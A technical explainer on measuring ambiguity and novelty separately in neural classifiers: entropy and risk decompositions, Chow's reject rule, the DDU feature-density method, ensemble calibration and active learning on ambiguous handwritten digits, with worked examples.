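# Using separate ambiguity and novelty scores to decide when an AI system asks for a label, answers, hedges or hands over to a human

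## Two reasons to be unsure, and the responses open to a system

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers are now neural networks, which learn from examples that people have labelled and give every label a probability. These probabilities must add up to one, so a classifier produces an answer for every input, even when no label on its list fits. Anyone who deploys such a system needs to know when to rely on its answer and what should happen otherwise.

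A classifier that reads handwritten digits, with the labels 0 to 9, might be given three images: a clean 7, a hurried stroke that could be a 4 or a 9, and a photograph of a shoe. It should simply answer on the first. Each of the other two gives a different reason for doubt.

The hurried stroke creates *ambiguity*, which is uncertainty that remains because the input, as given, has more than one correct label. Fifty people would split between 4 and 9. The technical name is aleatoric uncertainty, and its defining feature is that more training data does not remove it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a widely used survey by Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman, illustrates this with a fair coin. A learner that sees enough tosses becomes certain that the coin is fair but gets no better at predicting the next toss.

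The reason to be unsure about the shoe is its *novelty*, meaning how unlike the training data it is. The shoe is *out-of-distribution*, meaning that it does not come from the source that supplied the training images, while the two digits are *in-distribution*. Asking how ambiguous the shoe is makes little sense, because ambiguity depends on which digits people would assign to an image, and people would not assign a digit to a shoe. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point formally (the label probabilities are undefined where inputs never occur). The paper tests DDU, a method that gets separate ambiguity and novelty scores from a single network, on much the same trio, built from public image sets: clean digits, digits with several plausible labels, and pictures of clothing.

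A third term, *epistemic uncertainty*, overlaps with novelty. It is uncertainty due to what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. If the training set gained a few hundred labelled shoes and an eleventh label for them, the classifier would no longer be uncertain about shoes. Engineers tend to measure novelty and treat the result as epistemic uncertainty, because unfamiliar inputs are often the ones a model has learned least about. This is often reasonable, but the two quantities can differ.

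*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest argument that epistemic uncertainty is not a reliable measure of novelty. As a training set of digits grows without limit, the model's epistemic uncertainty about its parameters shrinks towards zero, but a shoe remains just as foreign to the training data. Li and colleagues tested this with a model trained on airplanes, dogs and trucks that kept a probability distribution over the parameters of its last layer. As the training set grew, the model got worse at spotting foreign inputs, until its performance was close to that of a model with no representation of epistemic uncertainty. They also point out that a cat-and-dog classifier may label an airplane with full confidence if the airplane has the features that separate cats from dogs.

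Researchers do not agree on what epistemic uncertainty is. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, finds it defined by disagreement between models, by the number of models that could explain the data, and by how much training data lies nearby. The same learner can score at the top of the scale under one definition and at the bottom under another. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) calls existing discussions incoherent and proposes starting from the decision at stake and the loss attached to it. This is sound advice for a system that has to act on its scores, and the second decomposition below follows it.

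### What an unsure system can do

The digit reader can *answer*, giving one label and letting it stand. It can *abstain*, giving no answer and leaving the field on the form blank, without passing the decision to anyone in particular. In a *hand-off*, it passes the live decision to a human, such as a clerk who reads the digit instead. (If the system is an agent carrying out a task, the human may take over the whole task.) A *hedged output* is an answer that shows its doubt, such as the set "4 or 9", or a probability for each. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) connects such partial rejection to conformal prediction, which produces sets of labels with a guaranteed error rate. The last response is a *query*, a request for a human label that will join the training set. A model that learns in rounds and chooses its own queries in each is doing *active learning*. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues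 (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, state its goal as the best model from the least data.

A query and a hand-off look alike because both show an image to a person, and one person may respond to both with the same click. The value of a hand-off is the loss it prevents on the present case, whereas the value of a query comes from using the retrained model on later cases, and the present case may not benefit.

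Handing an input to a human can be useful even when the resulting label adds little to training. Suppose a clerk settles the hurried stroke by looking at the rest of the postcode. The letter goes to the right town, but the label is of little use to a classifier that sees only the one digit, because the next such stroke will be just as ambiguous. The same may be true of the shoe, if shoes turn up once in a million images and a label for one would hardly ever be useful again. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of systems that can decline to answer, note that outliers are of no interest in active learning for this reason, while catching them is the priority for a system in use. They add that querying the inputs a deployed system has rejected can still be useful, since some will belong to new kinds of data that will keep appearing.

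### Splitting the entropy, and splitting the risk

Entropy is the usual measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. For labels with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. Entropy is 0 bits when one label is certain, 1 bit when two labels are equally likely, and about 3.3 bits when all ten digits are equally likely.

An ensemble is a group of networks, each trained separately on the same task, whose probabilities the system averages. The entropy of that average, the *predictive entropy*, splits exactly into two parts:

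predictive entropy = mutual information + expected entropy

H[y | x, D] = I[y; θ | x, D] + E_θ H[y | x, θ]

Here x is the input, y its label, D the training data and θ the parameters of one member. The expected entropy is the average of the members' individual entropies and serves as the measure of ambiguity. The *mutual information* is the remaining part of the predictive entropy, which comes from disagreement between members, and serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

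Ensembles A and B each contain four networks. Ensemble A receives the hurried stroke, and every member gives 4 and 9 equal probability. Ensemble B receives a digit in a handwriting style missing from its training data, though anyone who writes that way can read it at once. Two of its members are almost sure it is a 4, and the other two are almost sure it is a 9.

| | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
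| Members' probability of "4" | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Averaged probability of "4" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predictive entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected entropy | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.92 bits |

Predictive entropy is the same in cases A and B, so no threshold on it can separate them. The probability of the best label is also the same, at 0.5. But a few dozen labelled examples of the new handwriting would probably resolve B, while no number of labels would help with A. Houlsby and colleagues based their query score on this difference. The score is high for inputs on which the ensemble as a whole is unsure but each member is confident.

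Mukhoti and colleagues explain why the single score's flaw so often goes unnoticed. When one part of the predictive entropy is known to be small, the total is a good measure of the other part. Curated benchmarks contain few ambiguous images, so the total detects foreign inputs well on them, but it can fail on messier data.

The entropy split also fails when all the members are confident in the same wrong answer. If all four label the shoe a 7 with probability 0.99, the predictive entropy is 0.08 bits and the mutual information is zero. Mutual information measures disagreement between members, so it can't detect an unfamiliar input when they agree, which is one reason to measure novelty separately.

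The second decomposition concerns loss, the penalty for a wrong or badly hedged answer. The *risk* of a model on an input is its expected loss there. The *Bayes risk* is the expected loss of the best possible predictor, one that knows the true label probabilities. *Regret* is the difference:

risk = Bayes risk + regret

Suppose that 60% of the people who make a certain stroke mean a 4 and 40% mean a 9, and that every wrong label counts as a loss of 1. The best possible predictor chooses 4 and has an expected loss, called the Bayes risk, of 0.4. A model that predicts 9 has a risk of 0.6, so its regret is 0.2. The Bayes risk comes from the ambiguity of the stroke, and the regret comes from the model not having learned the odds.

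The size of the regret depends on the loss. Consider a model that predicts 4 with a probability of 0.9. If only the label counts, its regret is zero, because it gives the same label as the best predictor. If the system has to report probabilities and is scored by the logarithmic loss, −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true label, its risk is 1.42 bits against a Bayes risk of 0.97, so its overconfidence results in a regret of 0.45 bits.

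In practice nobody knows the true 60%, so a model has to estimate its regret. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, do this by averaging over all the parameter settings that the training data leave plausible. When a wrong label has a loss of 1, the expected regret is the average of the ensemble members' highest probabilities minus the highest probability in their averaged prediction. This is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for ensemble A and 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49 for ensemble B. The total expected risk is 0.5 for both. Under the logarithmic loss, the expected regret equals the mutual information, so the two decompositions agree under that loss.

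Franc and Paplham also simulated rejecting inputs by total risk and by expected regret, using cubic curves, noisy data and 3,000 repetitions. With little training data, the two rules gave nearly the same result because ignorance made up most of the total risk. With more data, noise made up most of it and the results differed. Rejecting by expected regret left the lowest regret on the accepted inputs at every training set size. This is to be expected in a setting simple enough to compute every quantity exactly, which cannot be done for real networks.

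Regret also makes the difference between novelty and epistemic uncertainty precise. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out that the best possible score for detecting foreign inputs is the ratio of how common an input is in the foreign source to how common it is in the familiar one. This ratio doesn't depend on labels or losses. The shoe is an extreme case. If every digit counts as wrong for a shoe, the best possible digit reader does no better on it than the worst, so the regret is zero even though the novelty is as high as possible.

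Paplhám and colleagues also ranked fourteen methods on real images, first by how well each method's epistemic score picked out inputs with high regret, and then by how well it detected foreign inputs. One dataset was CIFAR-10H, which has 10,000 small photographs with about fifty human labels each, enough for a fair estimate of the true label probabilities. The two rankings were almost unrelated there, with correlations of 0.18 when the foreign images resembled the familiar ones and 0.04 when they did not. On a set of faces labelled by apparent age, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47. A good novelty detector may therefore be a good guide to regret on one task and a poor one on another, so builders have to check it on each task.

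### From one reject rule to two

The option of not answering is older than modern neural networks. The engineer C. K. Chow gave the classical rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Under this rule, a system rejects an input x when its most probable label is not probable enough, that is, when max P(label | x) < 1 − t. The best threshold t is the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error. If an office loses one minute to a blank field and five to a wrong digit, t is 0.2, and the system answers only when its best label has a probability of at least 0.8. With ten labels, the best one always has a probability of at least 0.1, so the system never rejects an input if the loss from a rejection is more than nine tenths of the loss from an error.

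Chow assumed that all classes and probabilities were known, so ambiguity was the only reason to reject and an input like the shoe could not occur. Bernard Dubuisson and Mylène Masson dropped this assumption in 1993, as Dalitz (2009) recounts in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*. They renamed Chow's option the "ambiguity reject" and added a "distance reject" for inputs too far from all the training examples. Dalitz argues that an extra label for "unknown" could not replace the distance reject, because the training data cannot show how unknown things are distributed.

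Dubuisson later applied both rules, each with its own threshold, to cars. Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999), in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, had training data from only two catalysts, one fresh and one worn to the legal emission limit, because ageing more on a test bench was too expensive. They set the penalty for an ambiguity reject at 0.3, so the system named a class only if its probability exceeded 0.7. It made a distance reject when the overall density of the training data at the measured point, f(x) = Σ P(class) f(x | class), fell below 0.02. A half-worn catalyst might match neither reference, and they preferred to reject it rather than call it good.

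The terms have changed since then. A 2003 review by Markou and Singh used "novelty detection", and Hendrickx and colleagues later used *ambiguity rejection* and *novelty rejection*. Their ambiguity rejection is broader than ambiguity as defined above, because it also covers a model too simple for its task, such as a straight line fitted to a curved boundary. Such a model may be unable to find the correct label even when the input has only one. Regret includes the resulting error, since it comes from the model.

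In the survey's examples from medical diagnosis, all the systems reject inputs only for ambiguity. This is partly because most classifiers, including neural networks, learn only how labels depend on inputs and do not explicitly model which inputs are common. Hendrickx and colleagues conclude that the outputs of these classifiers can support ambiguity rejection, but that novelty rejection needs a separate component that models the training data.

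## Computing the two scores from one network

DDU adds such a component to an ordinary classifier. It gets the novelty score from a density model fitted to the network's internal representations of the training images, and the ambiguity score from the label probabilities the network already produces. This requires one training run, one pass through the network per input and no foreign examples. *probly* (2026), which documents a software library of uncertainty methods, still defines both scores as Mukhoti and colleagues did.

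### The procedure

A builder who wants both scores takes five steps:

1. Train a residual network with spectral normalisation on the labelled data, using the usual cross-entropy loss.
2. Run every training image through the finished network once and record its *features* z, the D numbers that reach the final layer.
3. For each class c, compute the mean μ_c of its features, their covariance matrix S_c and the class's share π_c of the training set.
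4. For a new input, compute z and take the negative log of the summed class densities as its novelty.
5. Compute the entropy of the label probabilities, after temperature scaling, as its ambiguity.

In symbols, with N_c training images in class c out of N:

μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ z,  S_c = Σ (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ / (N_c − 1),  π_c = N_c / N

novelty = −log q(z), where q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, S_c)

ambiguity = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c, where p_c = exp(ℓ_c/T) / Σ_k exp(ℓ_k/T)

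N(z; μ_c, S_c) is the height at z of the Gaussian (bell-shaped) density for class c, and ℓ_c is the class's *logit*, the raw score from the final layer.

T is the temperature, a single positive number that the builder chooses to minimise the logarithmic loss on held-out labelled data. Logits of 2 and 0 give the first label a probability of 0.88 at T = 1, with an entropy of 0.53 bits. At T = 2 the probability falls to 0.73 and the entropy rises to 0.84 bits. Temperature scaling is meant to calibrate the probabilities, so that about 80% of answers with a probability of 0.8 should be right. It does not change the features, so the novelty score stays the same.

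The system checks the novelty score first. The entropy separates clear inputs from ambiguous ones when the density is high, but the system should ignore the entropy when the density is low.

The sign of the novelty score is easy to get wrong. A code listing in the appendix to Mukhoti and colleagues' paper stores the log density in a variable named for epistemic uncertainty, and flags an input as foreign when this variable exceeds the threshold. Log density is higher for familiar inputs, so anyone who copies the listing will flag the most familiar ones.

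The Gaussian formula also uses the inverse of the covariance matrix S_c, which exists only if the class has more than D training examples. Otherwise, implementers have to make the matrix invertible, usually by adding a small constant to its diagonal, and the scores then depend heavily on that constant. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common residual network with 512 features, on parts of Dirty-MNIST, a set of clear and ambiguous digits. The average log density of the test images was −2.7 × 10¹⁴ after training on 1% of the set, or about 120 images per class, and −1,279 after training on 10%. Near-singular matrices probably caused the first figure. Even with enough data, the score has no natural scale, so it can only be used to compare inputs under the same fitted model.

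### Why the features must preserve distances

The density model uses only the network's features, so it can detect an unfamiliar input only if the network places that input's features away from those of the training images. Ordinary training does not ensure this, and the features can overlap, a problem called feature collapse. For example, a digit classifier can reach a low loss by discarding everything about an image except a few strokes. A shoe with one slanting edge may then have features close to those of the 7s, where the density is high.

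To prevent it, the network should keep distances between inputs within bounds:

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(z₁, z₂) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

The lower bound keeps different inputs apart. The upper bound stops small changes, such as a little noise, from moving a familiar image far from its class.

Residual connections and spectral normalisation together help enforce these bounds. A residual block computes g(x) and adds it to the input, giving x′ = x + g(x). Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. If g stretches distances by a factor of at most L, the distance after the block lies between (1 − L) and (1 + L) times the distance before it. With L = 0.5, the block cannot bring two inputs closer than half their original distance. Without the added x, it could map both to the same point.

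The lower bound holds only when L is below 1. Mukhoti and colleagues used cross-validation to choose a limit of 3 for each layer in their digit experiment, so the argument does not guarantee a lower bound for their network. They also changed two details of the network to lose less of the input. To shrink an image on the shortcut, they averaged each two-by-two patch, whereas standard residual networks read only one of its pixels. In each layer, they scaled negative values to 1% of their size instead of setting them to zero, as the standard activation function does.

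Spectral normalisation improves novelty detection in some tests but not others. The usual measure of detection is AUROC, the probability that a random foreign input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one (50% is chance). Mukhoti and colleagues trained large residual networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on photographs of house numbers. Spectral normalisation raised the AUROC from 96.1% to 97.9%. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it made no difference on house numbers but raised the AUROC from 78.1% to 83.1% on Tiny-ImageNet, whose photographs look more like the training images.

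When spectral normalisation helps, preserving distances may not be the reason. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026), a method with spectral normalisation had a correlation of 0.65 with excess risk, a quantity close to regret, compared with 0.38 for a related method without it. Spectral normalisation also constrains the network in general, as other regularisers do, and the paper treats this as an alternative explanation that needs its own test.

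### Why one estimator should not supply both scores

The class densities already imply label probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class c is π_c N(z; μ_c, S_c) / q(z), and a builder could take its entropy and drop the softmax layer. Mukhoti and colleagues show why this usually gives a worse ambiguity score. Any model of features and labels together has a joint loss that splits into two parts:

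loss on features and labels = loss on labels given features + loss on features

Fitting one Gaussian per class, as DDU does, minimises the sum of two parts, one for the label probabilities and one for the density. The best-calibrated classifier minimises the first part, and the best density model minimises the second. At the minimum of the sum, the slopes of the two parts cancel, so unless both are zero, a small change to the parameters that improves the label probabilities makes the density worse, and vice versa. Both slopes can be zero if the classes form well-separated clusters, but ambiguous inputs are those that fall between clusters.

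Their example has three classes, each a Gaussian cloud in two dimensions, and 4% of the labels are wrong. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians in three ways (lower is better):

| What the fit minimises | Loss on labels given features | Loss on features |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on labels given features | 0.179 | 5.30 |
| Joint loss, as in DDU's density model | 0.217 | 4.76 |
| Loss on features | not applicable | 4.71 |

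The trade-off arises because Gaussians have to overlap to give an uncertain label, and stretching them until they overlap makes them fit the data loosely. The joint fit gave tight Gaussians with a narrow boundary between classes. At a marked point between two clouds, it gave one label almost all the probability, while the classifier's prediction had high entropy.

The same thing happened on CIFAR-10. Labels from the Gaussians were right nearly as often as labels from the softmax layer (95.9% against 96.0%), but the Gaussians' average calibration error was 4.1 percentage points, against 2.2 for the softmax layer. Temperature scaling reduced the softmax layer's error to about 0.9 points. A system that only needs a label could therefore use either source, but one that compares entropy with a threshold should use the softmax layer.

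The result covers mixtures with one Gaussian per class, not all density models. The proof includes a counterexample, a model that puts a very narrow peak of density on every training point and achieves the lowest possible loss on every measure. But this model has only memorised the training set and would classify nearly every new input as novel.

Softmax entropy is no better as a novelty score. Suppose a single ensemble had made ensemble A's predictions for the hurried stroke and ensemble B's for the unfamiliar handwriting. Its members' average entropy would be 0.92 bits lower for the handwriting, so at least one member, used alone, would rate the handwriting as much less novel than the stroke. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if an ensemble disagrees more on one input than on another, and its predictive entropies for the two are similar, some of its members have lower entropy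 on the input with more disagreement. They also trained 30 networks identically on CIFAR-10 and found that their entropies on images of house numbers varied widely between networks.

### A worked example with one feature

Consider a digit reader with two labels, 4 and 9, and a single feature. The 4s have a mean of −2 and the 9s a mean of 2, both with a variance of 1, and the classes are equally common. The density is

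q(z) = ½ N(z; −2, 1) + ½ N(z; 2, 1)

and the best softmax layer gives 9 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−4z)). The Gaussians imply the same probability here, because the data really do consist of two Gaussians.

| Input | z | Density | Novelty (−ln q) | Probability of 9 | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 9 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.9997 | 0.004 bits |
| Hurried stroke | 0 | 0.054 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
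| Shoe | 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 19.6 | above 0.9999 | below 0.001 bits |

Any novelty threshold between 3 and 19 separates the shoe from the other two inputs, and an entropy threshold of half a bit then separates the stroke from the clear 9. The shoe has the lowest entropy of the three, so a system using entropy alone would treat it as the clearest 9.

This result depends on the distance between the classes. Suppose the means are at −5 and 5, so that a clear 9 sits at z = 5, and the shoe is at z = 10. The stroke at z = 0 then has a novelty of 13.4 and the shoe 14.1. Both lie five standard deviations from the nearest mean, and the stroke's density is only twice the shoe's, because both Gaussians contribute to the stroke's density. A threshold with any safety margin would flag the stroke as novel. Mukhoti and colleagues criticise an earlier single-network method, DUQ, on similar grounds. DUQ scores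 inputs by their distance to class centres, so an ambiguous input between two centres looks far from both.

The calculation assumes that the training set contained no such strokes. Suppose instead that half of the training images are hurried strokes, with features centred on 0 with a variance of 1, and that labellers split evenly between 4 and 9. Each class now mixes clear digits with hurried strokes, so its fitted mean moves towards 0 and its variance grows.

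| | No strokes in training | Half the training images are strokes |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted means | −5 and 5 | −2.5 and 2.5 |
| Fitted variance | 1 | 7.25 |
| Novelty of clear 9 (z = 5) | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Novelty of stroke (z = 0) | 13.4 | 2.3 |
| Novelty of shoe (z = 10) | 14.1 | 6.5 |

The stroke now has a lower novelty score than the clear 9. In *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) observed this pattern with DDU on real images, where digits with several plausible labels tended to have a higher density than digits with one. Ambiguity can therefore raise or lower the novelty score, depending on how many ambiguous examples the training set contains.

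The example also shows the mismatch between the two objectives. Applying Bayes' rule to the wide Gaussians gives the clear 9 an entropy of 0.20 bits, although fewer than one in 100,000 labels at that point would be a 4.

### Costs, and the comparison with an ensemble

Fitting the Gaussians takes about ND² + CD³ operations for N training images, D features and C classes. The first term is for computing the covariance matrices and the second is for inverting them. Scoring an input takes about CD² operations. For ten classes and the 640 features of the large CIFAR networks, this is about 4 million multiplications, compared with roughly five billion for the pass through the network.

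With many classes, the computation and memory needed are no longer negligible. ImageNet, a standard photograph benchmark, has 1,000 classes, and a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. Scoring one image takes about 4 billion multiplications, as many as running the network itself, and the covariance matrices fill about 17 gigabytes. Sharing one matrix across all classes would remove most of the storage, but Mukhoti and colleagues found that separate matrices detect foreign inputs better.

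An ensemble of M networks needs M training runs and M passes per input. It provides mutual information and expected entropy, the two parts of the entropy split, and usually better accuracy. In active learning, where every round requires retraining, Mukhoti and colleagues found DDU three times as fast as a three-network ensemble. They also compared feature density with the mutual information of five networks for detecting images from other datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, density reached 97.9% AUROC on house numbers and mutual information 97.2%. With CIFAR-100, density did much better on house numbers (87.5% against 77.0%) and about the same on Tiny-ImageNet (83.1% against 82.8%), but the ensemble classified more test images correctly (82.8% against 81.0%).

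Steger and colleagues got much worse results from DDU with the same type of network on CIFAR-100. Its AUROC was 70.7% for house numbers and 54.1%, barely above chance, for Tiny-ImageNet, where plain softmax entropy reached 82.8%. They suggest that density cannot separate images from other datasets when those images share features with the training set, but that does not explain the gap between the two papers. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, fewer than the network's 640 features, so none of the covariance matrices can be inverted without adjustment. A difference in how the two teams adjusted them may partly explain the gap. A builder with few training images per class should not count on the better figures.

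Density and mutual information are also less interchangeable than the detection results suggest. Mukhoti and colleagues report correlations of 0.81 and 0.96 between novelty and mutual information on two datasets, but each correlation is calculated from only three pairs of averages, one for each training set size. The correlations show that both scores fall as the training set grows, but not whether the scores rank individual inputs alike. For example, if all ensemble members confidently label an image of a shoe as a 7, mutual information will be low, but the novelty score can still be high.

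A single network also can't capture the uncertainty that shows up as disagreement between networks that have reached quite different solutions. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes this limitation in SNGP, a related method that puts a probabilistic output layer on distance-preserving features. SNGP otherwise matches an ensemble's calibration and detection with little more computation than one pass. DDU has the same limitation because it also uses only one trained network.

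### Repulsive last layers and joint calibration

Steger and colleagues compute an ensemble's two scores from one network. They freeze a trained network and replace its final layer with n separate linear layers, or heads, which all take the same features as input. With D features and K classes, this adds (D × K + K) × n parameters. For 512 features, ten classes and ten heads, that is 51,300 parameters, compared with about 11 million in a ResNet-18.

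Heads that share features tend to agree too much, so training adds a repulsion term that penalises heads for making similar predictions on a set of *repulsion samples*. These can be unlabelled images from another source, or training images cut into patches and shuffled until no label applies. The heads still have to fit the labelled data, so they learn to agree on familiar images and disagree elsewhere.

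On Dirty-MNIST, ten heads with shuffled patches separated foreign images from ambiguous digits with an AUROC of 98.6%, compared with 93.9% for five full networks and almost 100% for DDU. The ten heads were better than DDU at telling ambiguous digits from clear ones (96.6% against 93.8%), and their calibration error was about a third of DDU's. Applying temperature scaling to DDU's softmax layer as a separate step would probably have narrowed the calibration gap, but Steger and colleagues did not do this.

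Detection depends heavily on the choice of repulsion samples. When Steger and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 training images as repulsion samples, the heads disagreed on familiar inputs, and detection of Tiny-ImageNet fell to 44.8%, worse than chance. The method also depends on the frozen features. If the network gives a shoe the same features as a 7, no set of heads can tell them apart.

Both kinds of ensemble can be miscalibrated in two ways at once, with members that are individually too cautious and collectively too similar. Ordinary temperature scaling cannot correct this, because one number moves all the probabilities in the same direction. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use two constants. The first, c₁, is a temperature for every member. The second, c₂, stretches or shrinks the spread of the members' logits f_m around their mean f̄:

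p(x) = (1/M) Σ_m softmax( [(1 − c₂) f̄(x) + c₂ f_m(x)] / c₁ )

They try a grid of values and keep the pair with the lowest logarithmic loss on labelled calibration data.

With two members, two labels and c₁ = 1, each member can be described by the difference between its two logits. If both differences are 2, the averaged probability is 0.88 whatever the value of c₂. If the differences are 4 and 0, the average is 0.74 with c₂ = 1. Setting c₂ = 2 changes the differences to 6 and −2 and lowers the average to 0.56. Raising c₂ therefore reduces confidence only where the members disagree, but it affects more than epistemic uncertainty. In this example the expected entropy also falls, from 0.57 to 0.28 bits, so anyone who uses it as the ambiguity score should set the threshold after calibration.

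Heiss and colleagues tested the method mainly on text classification with fine-tuned language models. It lowered the logarithmic loss by up to 15% and the average size of prediction sets by up to 20%, and five calibrated members often did better than fifty with ordinary temperature scaling. Smaller sets can save human time. Heiss and colleagues note that if sets with one label need no human and all the rest have two labels, reducing the average size from 1.2 to 1.1 halves the number of interventions.

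JUCAL works on any ensemble that outputs probabilities, which would include the heads of a repulsive last layer. It cannot calibrate DDU's density, because the density is not a label probability and so has no logarithmic loss to minimise against labels. It also cannot help when all members agree on an input unlike the training data, because it scales the spread between their predictions, and a spread of zero stays at zero.

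## Choosing which inputs to have labelled

Labels are usually the expensive part of training a classifier. A postal service can scan a million handwritten digits for very little, but it has to pay someone to read every digit that it wants to train on. Active learning tries to spend that money on the images that will improve the model most. It works in a loop:

1. Train the model on the images labelled so far. In the first round these are a small *seed set*.
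2. Compute a score for every image in the *pool*, the collection of images that nobody has labelled yet.
3. Query the images with the highest scores.
4. Add the new labels to the training set and return to step 1, until the money runs out or the model is good enough.

The score in step 2 is the *acquisition function*. The simplest choice is the entropy of the model's label probabilities, which is highest when the probabilities are spread evenly across the labels. Picking the images with the highest entropy often works reasonably well on clean data. It fails when the pool contains many ambiguous images, because their entropy stays high however much labelled data the model is trained on.

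### Why entropy wastes labels on ambiguous inputs

If a hurried stroke is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, the best a classifier can do is give each digit a probability of 0.5. The entropy of that prediction is 1 bit, so such strokes stay near the top of the list of inputs to label. In each round, the labeller reads a few more of them and the model learns almost nothing.

The loss is easy to calculate for a model that has only one thing to learn, the share of 9s among these strokes, and that starts by treating every share between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After n labels, split evenly between 4 and 9, the mutual information between the share and the next label is

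mutual information = 1 − (1/ln 2) Σ 1/k, summed from k = n/2 + 2 to n + 2

| Strokes labelled so far | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| 10 | 1 bit | 0.06 bits |
| 100 | 1 bit | 0.007 bits |

After a hundred labels, the next one is a fortieth as useful as the first, but the entropy has not changed. Mutual information, which Houlsby and colleagues use to choose queries, falls because it measures only the uncertainty that a label could remove. The novelty score based on feature density also falls, because hurried strokes no longer look unfamiliar once the training set contains enough of them.

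A better estimate of ambiguity makes this problem worse. When a network's entropy reflects the true label probabilities more accurately, an entropy-based acquisition function more reliably selects the images whose labels are closest to random.

### How the ambiguous digits were made

MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, is almost entirely legible, so Mukhoti and colleagues added generated ambiguous digits to make Dirty-MNIST.

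Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues started with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers (here 32) and rebuilds the image from that list. Averaging the lists for a 4 and a 9 and rebuilding an image from the average gives something between the two digits. The paper describes mixtures of two digits, but their released code mixes two, three or four in random proportions.

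Five small networks trained on MNIST then classified each mixture. The code discards an image if the mutual information of the five exceeds 0.07 bits, since disagreement between them suggests that the image isn't a digit. It also discards an image if the predictive entropy is below 0.07 bits, which means that the digit is too clear. From the roughly four million remaining images, it selects 6,000 for training and 6,000 for testing, oversampling the highly ambiguous ones. It then draws ten labels for each image at random from the networks' averaged probabilities.

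The "60,000 ambiguous images" in descriptions of the dataset are therefore 6,000 images with ten labels each. The labels come from networks, and nobody has checked whether people would choose the same digits in the same proportions.

Many of the images are also only slightly ambiguous. According to the counts printed with the code, the median entropy in the test half is about 0.59 bits, the same as when two labels have probabilities of 86% and 14%. Only about 28% of the images have an entropy of 1 bit or more.

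### The experiment

The pool contained 1,000 clean digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 randomly chosen, labelled clean digits, then labelled the 5 highest-scoring images in each round until they had 300 labels. In every round they trained the network for 100 passes through the data and kept the version with the best accuracy on a validation set. They repeated the procedure on a pool of clean MNIST digits for comparison.

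| Acquisition function | Clean pool: labels needed for 90% accuracy | Pool with 60 ambiguous images per clean one |
|---|---|---|
| Feature density (DDU) | 160 | 70% accuracy at 240 labels |
| Mutual information, three networks | 155 | About as good as density |
| Predictive entropy, three networks | 185 | Worse than density |
| Softmax entropy, one network | 245 | Never above about 50% |

Ambiguity does not explain all of the difference between 70% and 50%. Density also needed 85 fewer labels than softmax entropy on the clean pool, which contained hardly any ambiguous digits. The seed set probably explains part of that lead, because twenty random digits miss about one of the ten classes on average. A network trained without any 8s may confidently label an 8 as a 3, and its low entropy then leaves the 8 in the pool. The density score may still select the 8, because the 8's features may lie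 away from those of the labelled digits. Using three networks instead of one, while still scoring by entropy, saved 60 of those 85 labels.

Comparing the two ensemble scores is more informative, because both come from the same kind of ensemble and differ only in whether they include the expected entropy. Mutual information, which leaves it out, needed 30 fewer labels than predictive entropy on the clean pool and did much better on the ambiguous pool. Density's lead over predictive entropy on the ambiguous pool also widened as the training set grew. The calculation for the hurried stroke predicts this, since labels for ambiguous images lose their value as they accumulate.

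Density gave much worse results on the ambiguous pool when Mukhoti and colleagues used VGG-16, an older architecture without residual connections, as expected from the argument for distance-preserving features. The single-network methods SNGP and DUQ, which do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, also did much worse than DDU.

They also ran a larger test on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, starting with 1,000 labels and adding 500 at a time up to 20,000. Density again beat softmax entropy and was competitive with the ensemble, so its advantage is not limited to digits or very small training sets.

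### The seed set, the test set and the missing baseline

A seed set of clean digits makes ambiguous digits novel. At the start, then, a density score should favour the very images that it is supposed to avoid. The one-feature digit reader from the previous section, with 4s centred on −5 and 9s on 5, shows how this can correct itself. Suppose that the seed set has 20 clear digits, that the first ten queries are all hurried strokes, and that their labels split evenly:

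| Strokes among the labelled images | Novelty of a stroke | Novelty of a clear 9 | Entropy of a stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 13.4 | 1.6 | 1 bit |
| 5 of 25 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1 bit |
| 10 of 30 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 1 bit |

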